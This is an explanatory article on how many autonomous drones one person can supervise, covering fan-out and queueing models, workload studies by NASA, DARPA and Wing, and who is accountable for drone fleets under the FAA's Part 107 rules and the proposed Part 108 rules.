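Suppose a company's drones photograph buildings to look for damage. Each drone works by itself for 270 seconds on average and then needs 30 seconds of its supervisor's time. It takes up 30 of every 300 seconds, or a tenth of the supervisor's attention, so one supervisor has enough attention for ten drones. Olsen and Goodrich called this number the fan-out, or FO:

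FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 270/30 + 1 = 10.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains that the "+ 1" is the drone the supervisor has just left. While that drone works alone for 270 seconds, the supervisor can help nine others for 30 seconds each, and must then return to the first.

Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable performance, and a stricter standard shortens the neglect time. If the company wants sharper photographs, and the drones can produce them for only 120 seconds without help, fan-out falls to 5. Flying the drones more slowly can lengthen the neglect time, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that this may achieve nothing. At half speed the drones might need help every 540 seconds and fan-out would rise to 19, but 19 slow drones would photograph no more than ten fast ones.

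The formula applies only to identical drones that work independently. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each machine can be left alone long enough for the supervisor to deal with the rest. If one of the ten drones has a poor sensor and needs help after only 60 seconds, the fleet is too large, because helping the other nine takes 270 seconds. This is true even though the average neglect time falls only to 249 seconds.

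### Why people manage fewer machines than the formula predicts

Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long each ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high, because people running the robots saw dead ends coming and changed the route early, or gave the robots short tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones.

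Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Their version of fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. In the inspection example, this is 10 if a drone keeps working while the supervisor helps it, and 9 if it hovers, because the drone getting help is then not counted.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people handle, and that actual fan-out drops further below its potential as the gap between the two times grows. For example, if inspection drones can manage by themselves for 270 seconds, a nervous supervisor who checks each one after 150 seconds can handle six instead of ten,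 while one who trusts them for 400 seconds will leave each one stuck for 130.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations are more varied. If each intervention takes 45 seconds with ten drones on the screen, fan-out is 270/45 + 1, or 7. A company that calculates a fan-out of ten by testing one drone may therefore find that the figure is too high when a supervisor has ten drones.

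Xu and colleagues applied the formula to the simulated building inspections in FleetScape. The drones needed a person to relaunch them after charging (about 5 seconds), fly them manually after a lost GPS signal or a collision warning (38 seconds), and change their routes (51 seconds). Weighted by frequency, the average intervention took 24.8 seconds, and each drone needed one every 263 seconds, so fan-out was about 10.6. They call this an upper bound because radio delays, poor video and greater danger would probably lengthen interventions in real flights. They consider five to ten drones practical.

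### The cost of waiting

The basic formula works only if each drone needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting, which has three sources:

- Queues: the supervisor is busy with another drone.
- The interaction itself: the supervisor has turned to the drone but is still working out what to do.
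- Lost situation awareness: the supervisor hasn't noticed that the drone needs help.

Interaction time already includes the second delay. The other two make up the waiting time, WT, in the corrected formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each inspection drone waits 30 seconds for the supervisor's attention, which is as long as the intervention itself takes, fan-out falls to 270/60 + 1, or 5.5. One person can then supervise five drones instead of ten.

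Cummings and Mitchell measured delays in a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft attacking enemy air defenses. The longest delays came from lost awareness, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for the interaction itself and 35 seconds for queues. In the busier sessions, accounting for these delays lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the computer helped.

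The fall was 36 percent even when the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person objected. People whose computer warned of busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work did badly, because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain, but advice about future work can plausibly distract someone from a present problem.

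The correction is rough. It makes sense to add the time a supervisor wastes before noticing a problem to the time each intervention takes. But the formula also adds the time a drone waits in a queue, even though the supervisor spends that time working on another drone. Waits also get longer as the fleet grows, so a company can't measure them with four drones and use the figure for ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

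### When every drone needs help at once

In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, a server's utilization is the share of time it is busy. Here the server is the supervisor. Each inspection drone adds 10 percent, so a fan-out of ten means 100 percent utilization, with no time to rest or catch up. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above 70 percent, a common warning level that equals seven drones in the example.

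The table compares three fleet sizes. The average waits come from a standard queueing model in which each drone needs help at random moments, independently of the others, and interventions vary in length but average 30 seconds. The last column describes a storm that makes every drone stop and need help at once.

| Drones | Utilization if no drone has to wait | Average wait in ordinary conditions | Wait for the last drone in a storm |
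|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 7 | 70% | 29 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | 61 seconds | 270 seconds |

If ten drones need help at once and the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, the last one waits four and a half minutes while the other nine are helped. This wait can't be predicted from average utilization, which depends on how often drones need help over a long period. A storm may be too rare to change that average much.

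Improving the drones can lengthen the longest wait in a storm. If engineers double the neglect time to 540 seconds, fan-out rises to 19, and a company that trusts the formula will give each supervisor 19 drones. In a storm, the last drone will then wait 540 seconds. The longest wait in a storm always equals the neglect time when a fleet is as large as the basic formula allows, so the wait grows whenever the company uses an improvement in ordinary reliability to enlarge the fleet.

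*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests with a single robot, that one person overseeing ten robots as they learn to handle objects such as a test tube would be busy 8.5 to 31 percent of the time on average, depending on the task. The paper notes that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and it proposes staggering the robots' work so that fewer need help together. Staggering could also help with predictable demands on a drone supervisor, such as battery changes, but not with demands that can't be scheduled, such as those caused by a storm.

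San Francisco had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights along major routes. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

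Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. The fan-out formulas leave this out because they treat each machine as independent, but a supervisor who frees the wrong car first uses up interaction time without clearing the street.

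A company can plan for such events by asking how long a drone can safely wait. If each inspection drone can hover for 120 seconds before it has to land, one supervisor can reach five drones in time (120/30 + 1). This is the fan-out formula with the safe waiting time in place of the neglect time, and it is the better guide to fleet size for dangerous failures. Letting the drones land by themselves would raise the limit, provided there is somewhere safe to land.

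Supervisors can also share their drones. Suppose two people have ten drones each and a storm hits only one person's district. If both help, the last drone waits 120 seconds instead of 270. Sharing saves no time when the storm hits all 20 drones, and a colleague who takes over an unfamiliar drone may need more than 30 seconds to help it. The ratio of drones to people therefore still matters, although the psychologist John Senders, quoted by Porat and colleagues, thought it becomes irrelevant if one looks at the whole team.

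### Workload that grows more slowly than the fleet

Fan-out formulas suit machines that regularly need help, but they give absurd answers for machines that rarely do. In the earlier example, one delivery in 2,000 needs a person. If a delivery lasts ten minutes and an intervention takes 30 seconds, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 40,001. Most of the supervisor's job is watching the drones, and one person could not watch that many, even with enough time for the interventions.

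Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a joint project between Oregon State University and Wing, modeled the watching instead. The software they used for predicting workload normally adds the same amount for every extra aircraft. They thought this was wrong for drones that deal with most problems themselves, because the supervisor mainly scans a screen and people can scan many items efficiently. Their formula is

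*w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*),

where *w* is the predicted workload, *n* is the number of aircraft, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and *r* sets how quickly workload grows. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as *n* increases.

Adams and colleagues set *r* at 0.5. Thirty aircraft then produce a workload of 2.70*a* and 90 aircraft produce 3.25*a*, so tripling the fleet raises the workload by about a fifth. The workload would triple if every aircraft added the same amount. They based the value of 0.5 on earlier research projects, not on measurements of Wing's pilots, and with a larger *r* the extra aircraft would add more to the workload.

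The formula assumes that an operator can tell at a glance whether a drone is all right. This may be true of a map on which healthy drones look alike and a faulty one turns red. But the original display that Porat and colleagues tested showed the health of only one drone at a time. With a display like that, checking twice as many drones takes twice as long.

The logarithm also describes only routine monitoring, so Adams and colleagues added the work caused by unexpected events separately. They predicted that increasing the fleet from about 30 aircraft to about 76 would raise routine workload by roughly a fifth, while two encounters with crewed aircraft would raise workload by about half, even with the smaller fleet. A regulator that limited only the number of drones would therefore overlook the larger effect of such encounters.

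The formula also has no maximum. Workload keeps rising slowly as aircraft are added, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. Adams and colleagues' model predicted an average workload in the overload range for every fleet they tested, but the workload they measured in Wing's pilots was generally normal. Their curve may have the right shape, but its predictions were too high to show where the limit is.

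### What the formulas leave out

A supervisor who presses "resume" whenever a drone stops, without looking at the problem, needs perhaps 5 seconds each time, which gives a fan-out of 55 under the basic formula. The formula includes the length of interventions but not their quality, so a company that judges supervisors by fan-out will reward the ones who check least.

Researchers can't easily fix this by measuring more carefully. Cummings and Mitchell's software recorded every mouse click, so they knew when a person was working on a particular aircraft. They couldn't determine from the clicks when that person had understood the aircraft's situation, so they had to leave this part of the delay in the interaction time.

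Larger fleets make the problem harder because supervisors begin to command drones in groups. According to *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), large-scale supervision requires group control, but this leaves a person less able to observe and direct each machine. If a supervisor sends 20 drones to a new district with one command and one of them hits a crane, the log will record who gave the order but not whether that person knew where the drone was.

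A company has to test directly whether someone understands a fleet well enough to answer for it. Xu and colleagues did this by pausing their simulation, hiding the display and asking the pilots how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

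## What experiments with many drones have found

Experiments have found very different limits on how many drones one person can handle. In one, military drone pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage. In another, delivery pilots had an average of about 76 drones in the air and showed no sign of overload. The two groups had very different jobs, although researchers describe both as supervising drones.

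### One pilot with one, three or five aircraft

NASA had developed displays that help drone pilots avoid other aircraft, but that work assumed one drone per pilot (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018, *Multi-UAS HITL*). To test the displays with larger fleets, the team had 15 active-duty drone pilots each fly three 40-minute simulator sessions, one session each with one, three and five simulated aircraft modeled on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone (Monk, Rorie and colleagues, *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). The order of the sessions varied from pilot to pilot.

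The pilots had two main jobs. They had to keep a safe distance from other traffic, with the help of an alert that turned from yellow to red as a conflict became urgent. They also had to send their aircraft to points on a map and have them circle each one for four or five minutes, timing every visit with an on-screen stopwatch.

| Aircraft per pilot | Conflicts in which the pilot lost safe separation | Average time off course after a conflict | Average time circling longer than required | Average missions completed |
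|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 86 | 46 seconds | 16 seconds | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1 of 90 | 60 seconds | 76 seconds | 9.3 |
| 5 | 2 of 89 | 70 seconds | 214 seconds | 12.7 |

Safety declined very little. Only one of the three losses of separation came from a slow response. In the other two, pilots returned to their route too soon. When conflicts came one at a time, pilots with five aircraft responded about as fast as pilots with one.

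Pilots found it harder to handle two conflicts at once. They usually dealt first with the aircraft on their main display, which took about 17 seconds, and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other aircraft. Sometimes they did not notice the second conflict until its alert turned red and sounded again.

Efficiency suffered much more. Going from one aircraft to three added about 3.2 missions per extra aircraft, but going from three to five added only about 1.7. Pilots with five aircraft left them circling more than three minutes longer than necessary. Pilots also returned to course late, because the system sounded an alarm when a conflict began but not when it ended. Monk and colleagues concluded that extra aircraft significantly delayed the actions that no alert prompted.

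The safety result is limited because every session had six planned conflicts, regardless of fleet size. The pilots showed that they could handle the same number of conflicts spread over more aircraft. In real airspace, five aircraft would probably meet more traffic than one, and the sessions did not test whether pilots could handle the additional conflicts.

### Doubts about supervising ten

Another NASA team, at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, built its own control software to study larger fleets. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes the first tests, in which each participant ran only one aircraft. According to Aerospace America, the team later flew five drones at once, still with one supervisor per drone, and ran simulations in which one person watched several.

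The researchers also showed supervisors still pictures of how the screen would look with ten vehicles. The supervisors said so much information would leave them significantly less attention for the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

The supervisors were giving opinions about a picture, and nobody had tried to supervise ten vehicles with it. People can overestimate or underestimate what they could manage. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the team present its work, read too much into the result when she took it as the first practical indication of a limit, with anything above four aircraft a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told Aerospace America that the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation, and that the number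 of aircraft depends on what a company asks the supervisor to do.

### A hundred drones and a simulated supervisor

The FAA paid for a project to inform its rules on larger fleets, and ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reports the results. ASSURE is an alliance of universities that does drone research for the FAA. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, worked on this project and on the two studies described next.

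The team first reviewed about 100 papers. The experiments in them used between two and twenty vehicles and relied heavily on participants' ratings of their own workload. Very few recorded safety outcomes, such as collisions or lost aircraft, and none used real drones on missions like those companies are considering.

The team planned a simulation with human participants but dropped it in 2021 to do more computer modeling, partly because no suitable system was available. Its findings therefore concern a simulated supervisor. In the main model, this supervisor watched up to 100 drones, each making its own delivery. Fleet size and the number of drones launched together usually had the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small or absent.

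The procedure for emergencies made a large difference to the supervisor's workload. Workload rose only slightly if the supervisor could immediately pass a drone with a broken radio link to a colleague, but rose more if the supervisor had to deal with that drone while watching the others.

An emergency in the airspace lowered the supervisor's workload, because grounding drones left fewer to watch. Workload is therefore a poor guide to safety, since it can fall while many drones are making unplanned landings. In the delivery model, a simulated lack of sleep had a negligible effect on workload, but a tired supervisor may still take longer than a rested one to do the same work.

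The modelers had assumed that workload grows with the logarithm of fleet size, so the small effect of adding drones partly follows from that assumption. They also modeled a team of up to 11 drones that light fires along a ridge in response to a wildfire. These drones have to coordinate with one another, and their supervisor has to coordinate with people on the ground. Team size was the main influence on workload in this model.

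### A hundred robots in a mock town

The largest fleets of real machines in this research were military. Adams and colleagues deployed up to 250 vehicles at once in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes exercises that lasted several days each and took place in mock towns at military training sites, with more vehicles each time. The swarms of flying drones and ground robots had to gather information among buildings that could block radio signals.

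A single swarm commander ran each swarm, picking a "play" and making small adjustments to it rather than steering the robots. A play is a prepared plan that a group of robots carries out by itself. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing a play in American football.

Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors, and software used the readings to estimate their workload. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

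This is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots toward a goal, but weaker evidence that the person can look after each one, because a swarm can lose several robots and still complete its mission. A delivery company can't accept a crash in someone's garden as a routine loss. A few minutes of operator overload also matter more above a town.

Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* presents the research as relevant to both civilian and military swarms. That claim is reasonable for the method of commanding groups, but civilian swarms would need a different standard of success.

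### Six pilots and 76 delivery drones

Adams next worked with Wing. Its drones deal with most problems themselves, so Adams and colleagues expected that adding drones would not affect the pilots' performance. Six Wing pilots supervised simulated deliveries across a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. The researchers discarded a seventh pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings.

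Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first, three pilots had drones flying from 10 launch sites and three had drones flying from 24. In the second, all six had 24 sites and a much larger fleet. Each session had three quiet periods and three events: one aircraft with people on board approached, two such aircraft approached, and the weather turned bad.

The researchers first used a computer model to predict the pilots' workload. They then estimated it from the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, and asked the pilots to rate it. On their scale, 60 or more means overload and less than 20 means underload, or too little to do.

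| Session | Average drones in flight | Workload the model predicted | Workload from sensors | Workload the pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 launch sites | 27 | 77.8 | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| First, 24 launch sites | 31 | 77.8 | 29.4 | 20.8 |
| Second, 24 launch sites | 76 | 91.8 | 29.2 | 18.4 |

More than doubling the fleet did not significantly raise overall workload, except for a very small rise late in the period with two approaching aircraft. Pilots answered more than 92 percent of the questions about their situation correctly. Adams and colleagues wrote that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

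The workload finding is credible because the participants were professionals using their company's own display, and average workload was almost identical for small and large fleets. The sensors could probably detect overload, since Adams's group had used a similar method in the military exercises and found it often.

The logarithmic model described earlier overestimated the workload and put its peak in the wrong part of the hour. It predicted a peak when two aircraft approached, but with the large fleet, the sensors showed the lowest workload of the session at that point. The prediction was based on the assumption that pilots would handle the two aircraft separately. Adams and colleagues blame the modeling software and the lack of accurate workload models for this kind of job. A regulator would be unwise to set a fleet limit with such a model, but the experiment doesn't provide a limit either,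 because no pilot came close to one.

"Debunk" is still too strong a word, because six people are too few to rule out a modest effect and all six supervised the small fleet first. Several said they had not known what to expect in that session. The pilots knew the task by the second session, so practice may have offset the difficulty of supervising more drones. If half of them had started with the large fleet, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of fleet size. The size of the large fleet also varied, averaging about 90 drones in one week and 62 in the next, for reasons the researchers could not find.

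#### The change in the weather

The bad weather was the only event meant to make the pilots act. They were supposed to watch the approaching aircraft without stopping deliveries, but to pause all new flights once the weather turned. In the first session, four of the six had not paused new flights two minutes after the weather changed. Three still hadn't after more than five and a half minutes, and one of them was late again in the second session.

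The pilots had some excuse. The researchers could not alter the real weather service, so they put a text report on a slide and changed the text without sounding an alarm. They also told the first two pilots less than the others about when to expect an update. But monitoring the weather was part of the job, and most of the pilots failed to do it the first time they needed to.

The high score for awareness hides this failure because most of the questions were easy. Each session had 18, the same three in each of six periods. One asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and in four periods the researchers accepted any aircraft on the screen. The other two asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status, or expected its operation to change, in the next few minutes. The right answer to both was "no" in every period except the weather period. A pilot who named any aircraft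 and always said "no" would have answered at least 14 of the 18 correctly, or 78 percent. The pilots gave most of their wrong answers in the weather period, when their awareness mattered most.

#### What the pilots watched

Eye-tracking data help explain why the size of the fleet made so little difference. The pilots spent most of their time looking at the display of crewed aircraft. The display of their own drones took up about 21 percent of the recorded viewing time with the smaller fleets and about 18 percent with the large one. Divided equally among the drones in the air, that is roughly 24 seconds per drone over the whole session with the smaller fleets and 7.5 seconds with the large one.

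This was sensible because Wing's software assigned the orders and flew the drones, and a pilot's main command was to pause the system. Pausing stops further departures and takes the same effort with 76 drones as with 27. Wing's pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but Adams and colleagues left that command out because pilots rarely use it and it would have made the results more variable.

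Omitting the command most relevant to an accident made the experiment tidier, but a pause does nothing about a drone that is already heading for a greenhouse. The experiment therefore did not test whether a pilot could pick out one dangerous drone among 76 and bring it down in time. It also included no drone faults among its planned events.

Too little work may also be a problem, because the pilots often rated their workload with the large fleet as too low. An hour with three planned events can't show how well they would keep watch on a long shift with no events.

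Wing also had a commercial interest in the answer. It helped design the study and provided the pilots, the simulator and the training center. This is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the measurements, but not to dismiss them. The report sets them out in detail, including the awkward ones about the weather.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase that would vary the size of the area, the density of the drones and the variety of the terrain. These are good choices for pilots who mostly watch the airspace, since a larger area may contain more traffic and several kinds of weather at once. Changing the order of the sessions and restoring the command to land would also help.

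### When no alert comes

In both the NASA traffic study and the Wing study, people did well when an on-screen cue or a sound directed their attention. They did worse when they had to remember or notice something for themselves, such as the end of a circling pattern or a new line in a weather report. Pilots in the traffic study said the display should switch automatically to whichever aircraft was in danger, and about 70 percent would have let the software avoid urgent conflicts by itself.

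Such a display would probably help with two simultaneous conflicts, which gave those pilots the most trouble. It would also make a supervisor more dependent on the software to detect the danger. If a drone drifts off its route and the software misses it, the supervisor has to notice by scanning the screen.

The Wing data allow a rough estimate of how long a pilot might take to look at every drone. If the pilot looks at one drone at a time for one second each, and gives the drones the same share of attention as in the experiment, a full round takes a little over two minutes for the smaller fleets and about seven minutes for 76 drones. People can often take in several drones at a glance, which would shorten the round, but a drone whose position looks normal may need a longer look. Seven minutes could be a large part of a delivery flight, which ASSURE assumed lasts at most 20 minutes.

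Some researchers have begun to measure whether people know where their drones are, as well as how busy they feel. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) gave pilots increasing numbers of drones, asked them during the task where particular drones were, and timed how long their eyes took to respond. This measure is closer to what a supervisor needs in an emergency than a workload score is. But the question told pilots which drone to look for, and a supervisor would get no such prompt if the software missed a fault.

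Alerts can also draw attention away from everything else. In *NASA Study*, Chancey and Politowicz (2024) designed an experiment in which people watch recordings of two or four simulated air taxis and stop at intervals to do a memory task. The recording then freezes, and they answer questions about where each aircraft is and what it will do next. Chancey and Politowicz cite a 2014 experiment in which students watched up to three videos. Interrupted students understood the situation less well, although they were no worse at perceiving the basic facts. A drone supervisor who spends a minute on one alert may likewise recognize the symbols on the screen afterward but be unsure what the other drones are about to do.

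An experiment could test this dependence directly by letting the alert system fail without warning. It would need to include several fleet sizes and faults that could cause harm, such as a drone descending in the wrong place. Researchers could then compare how long people take to find the fault with how long they have to prevent the harm.

### Why the results differ

Chancey and Politowicz collected earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle, which ranged from two aircraft to twelve missiles. They also noted that one person at the delivery company Zipline had overseen 24 drones. Their own answer, taken from a 2007 paper, was "it depends", and the studies with human participants show what it depends on.

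| Study | Machines per person | What the machines did by themselves | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 | Held a course or circled | Choose destinations, time each visit and avoid traffic |
| Aerospace America, on NASA Langley | 10, in still pictures | Nothing, as no aircraft flew | Judge whether the display would be manageable |
| Oregon State University | More than 100 | Carried out group plans | Choose plans and adjust them |
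| Adams and colleagues | About 27 to 76 on average | Took orders, flew and delivered | Watch traffic and weather, and pause new flights |

In the NASA traffic study, each added aircraft required more decisions from the pilot, who had to choose its next destination and remember when to send it there. In the Wing study, an added drone required almost none. The results are consistent, because five aircraft that need individual decisions can fully occupy a person, while 76 that don't can leave that person with little to do.

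Present practice shows the same contrast. According to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025), Andrew Hately of the air traffic organization Eurocontrol told a July 2025 meeting that one person typically handles four drones in European operations, and up to ten in some. He also described a light show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, helped by four observers and a project manager. The drones in a light show follow a script, so the pilots do not have to decide where each one goes.

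Adams told the same meeting that the need to communicate, not the number of drones, had driven changes in performance and workload. This may be one reason companies that plan to carry passengers are starting with small numbers. In July 2026, AIN (2026) reported a simulation by NASA and Wisk, a Boeing company developing a four-seat air taxi, in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the aircraft shared routes around San Francisco Bay with conventional traffic and followed existing air traffic control procedures. The researchers measured the supervisor's awareness, workload and speed in answering messages.

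The number of problems matters too. In both the traffic study and the Wing study, the fleet grew but the number of planned events stayed the same, which made large fleets easier to supervise than they would probably be in practice, where faults tend to increase with the number of drones. If each drone needed a person's help once every ten hours of flight, for three minutes each time, a supervisor with 27 drones in the air would spend about 8 minutes of every hour helping them, and one with 76 would spend about 23. The Wing pilots spent no time helping individual drones, so their low workload applies only as long as drones hardly ever need such help.

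Samantha Emerson, a scientist at Aptima, which runs the working group for NASA, rightly told Urban Air Mobility News that the ideal ratio depends on more than the number of aircraft. But the number still matters, because adding drones of the same kind creates more chances for something to go wrong and leaves the supervisor less time to look at each.

### Whether a supervisor could answer for one drone

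These studies measured workload, reaction times, separation from traffic, completed missions and general awareness, but none measured accountability. A supervisor could do well on all of these measures and still know nothing about the particular drone that injures someone.

The Wing study comes closest to showing the problem. Its pilots could say whether deliveries were likely to continue, but nobody asked them to explain what a particular drone was doing. They probably could not have explained it, because they gave each drone only 7.5 seconds of attention in a session. That would not be the pilots' fault, since they watched what the company had told them to watch.

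Researchers could test, with little extra equipment, whether a supervisor has enough knowledge and power to answer for a single drone's flight. After a session, they could pick a drone at random and ask where it had gone, whether anything had looked wrong and what the supervisor could have done about it. In another session, they could make one drone fail while the supervisor has a working command to land it. If most trained supervisors could not answer for a flight, a company would have little reason to name them as the people accountable for individual drones, even if they felt relaxed while supervising.

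Future experiments could also test whether people feel less responsible for each drone as the fleet grows. In the earlier experiment on blame, supervisors felt less responsible when software left them only one option, but they watched one flight at a time. With a large fleet, a supervisor may have only one option, such as a pause, for dozens of drones at once.

ASSURE found that passing a drone to a colleague kept the first supervisor's workload low, and the Langley team plans to transfer "unhealthy" aircraft in the same way so that one person can concentrate on the problem. The colleague has more time for the drone but did not see how the trouble began, while the first supervisor may have seen only the beginning. If an experiment measures only their workload, the transfer would look like a success even if neither of them could explain a crash.

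## Who answers for a civilian fleet

In the United States, the pilot of a small commercial drone is personally responsible for its flight. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) established the rules, known as Part 107. Section 107.35 bars a person from flying more than one drone at a time. Section 107.19 makes the remote pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight and the final authority over it, so an investigator starts with one responsible pilot for each drone.

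The FAA can waive the rule that limits a pilot to one aircraft at a time, but it cannot waive the pilot's responsibility, so a pilot with permission to fly ten drones is directly responsible for all ten. Yet the rules assume a kind of control that nobody has over ten drones. Section 107.12, which Rupprecht Law reproduces, lets someone without a certificate handle the controls only under a remote pilot who can take over immediately. A pilot can do that for a trainee flying one drone, but a pilot with ten in the air can take over only one and must rely on software to fly the other nine.

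### From the pilot to the company

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which no one on the ground can see the drone directly. Its preamble describes a plan "to shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). The company that runs the drones would have to ensure that they fly safely and that its staff are fit for the work.

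The final rule is late. Congress told the FAA to issue it within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the rule was still under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had received it on 10 July. The final text may differ from the proposal.

Under the proposal, a company would appoint an operations supervisor, a manager who does not watch individual flights. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* makes this person responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with each aircraft's limits. The preamble calls the operations supervisor "directly responsible" for all the company's drones and the final authority over them, in nearly the same words that section 107.19 uses for the pilot. One person would thus take on the pilot's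 duty for a whole fleet, while knowing much less about each flight than a pilot does.

Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary to keep them safe. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), only qualified people whom the company has authorized may direct flights under section 108.310(b). Neither coordinators nor operations supervisors would need a pilot certificate.

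The proposed design rules exclude sticks, pedals and throttles from a coordinator's controls, and allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands such as changing speed, altitude or heading. Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the same model in the past 12 months, which is less than one ordinary shift. They could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest beforehand and one day off a week. The limits on hours guard against exhaustion, but attention starts to fade within the first half hour of a watch.

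Some drones might have no coordinator. DroneXL points out that a company would need one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions, which the FAA has to accept, call for one. The company and its operations supervisor would still answer for the flight. The FAA would therefore hold someone accountable for a drone that nobody is watching, whereas the argument for supervision links accountability to watching.

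### Who decides how many drones one person gets

Section 108.210(b) bars a company from giving a coordinator more drones than they can safely handle. Nilsson explains that the limit covers emergencies as well as normal flight. This matters because a coordinator who copes easily on an average day may have ten drones waiting for help in a storm. The manufacturer would state in its instructions how many drones one coordinator can oversee, and the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case.

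Case-by-case review makes sense because experiments have put the limit anywhere from three aircraft to more than 76, depending on the job. But the quality of the review will depend on the evidence the FAA asks for. A manufacturer can sell more drones if each customer needs fewer staff. Companies such as Wing and Zipline design the aircraft they fly, so the business that saves on wages may also write the instructions. The FAA could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring a test in which several drones fail together while trained coordinators are on duty.

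Under the proposal, a package delivery company could have up to 100 active drones with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of authorization. A larger fleet would require a certificate, which the law firm Pillsbury compares to the operating certificates of traditional aviation. The company would also need a formal training program and a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. Neither kind of authorization sets the number of staff. A company flying all 100 drones at once would need five coordinators under instructions that allowed 20 drones per coordinator, but only two under instructions that allowed 50.

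### Ratios in current use

Companies and regulators publish several kinds of drone-to-person ratio, which are not directly comparable. Manna's ceiling of ten drones per pilot doesn't show how many a pilot usually has. The Zipline figure of 24 is a number that one person had overseen. At Wing, the number changes with demand.

The ratio of drones to people also depends on which people are counted. The light show with 600 drones had 300 for each pilot, but only about 86 for each person when the observers and project manager are included. Delivery companies also employ people to load parcels, maintain aircraft and plan routes, and any of them can cause an accident. A regulator that asks only about pilots won't notice when a company cuts its mechanics to save money.

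Police drones have needed more people. The police department in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018 and used two people for each flight. A pilot on the launch roof watched the airspace, while an officer indoors directed the drone and studied the video. That is 20 times as many people per drone as the Manna waiver requires. The difference comes more from the work than from the aircraft, because somebody has to interpret police video as it arrives and tell officers on the ground what it shows, which parcel delivery doesn't require.

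Part 108 may not change this. Many public safety agencies fly under a separate FAA authorization, which DroneXL interprets the proposal as leaving in place. A police department could then keep a named pilot for each drone while a delivery company in the same city relied on a coordinator with no certificate.

### The dispute over pilots

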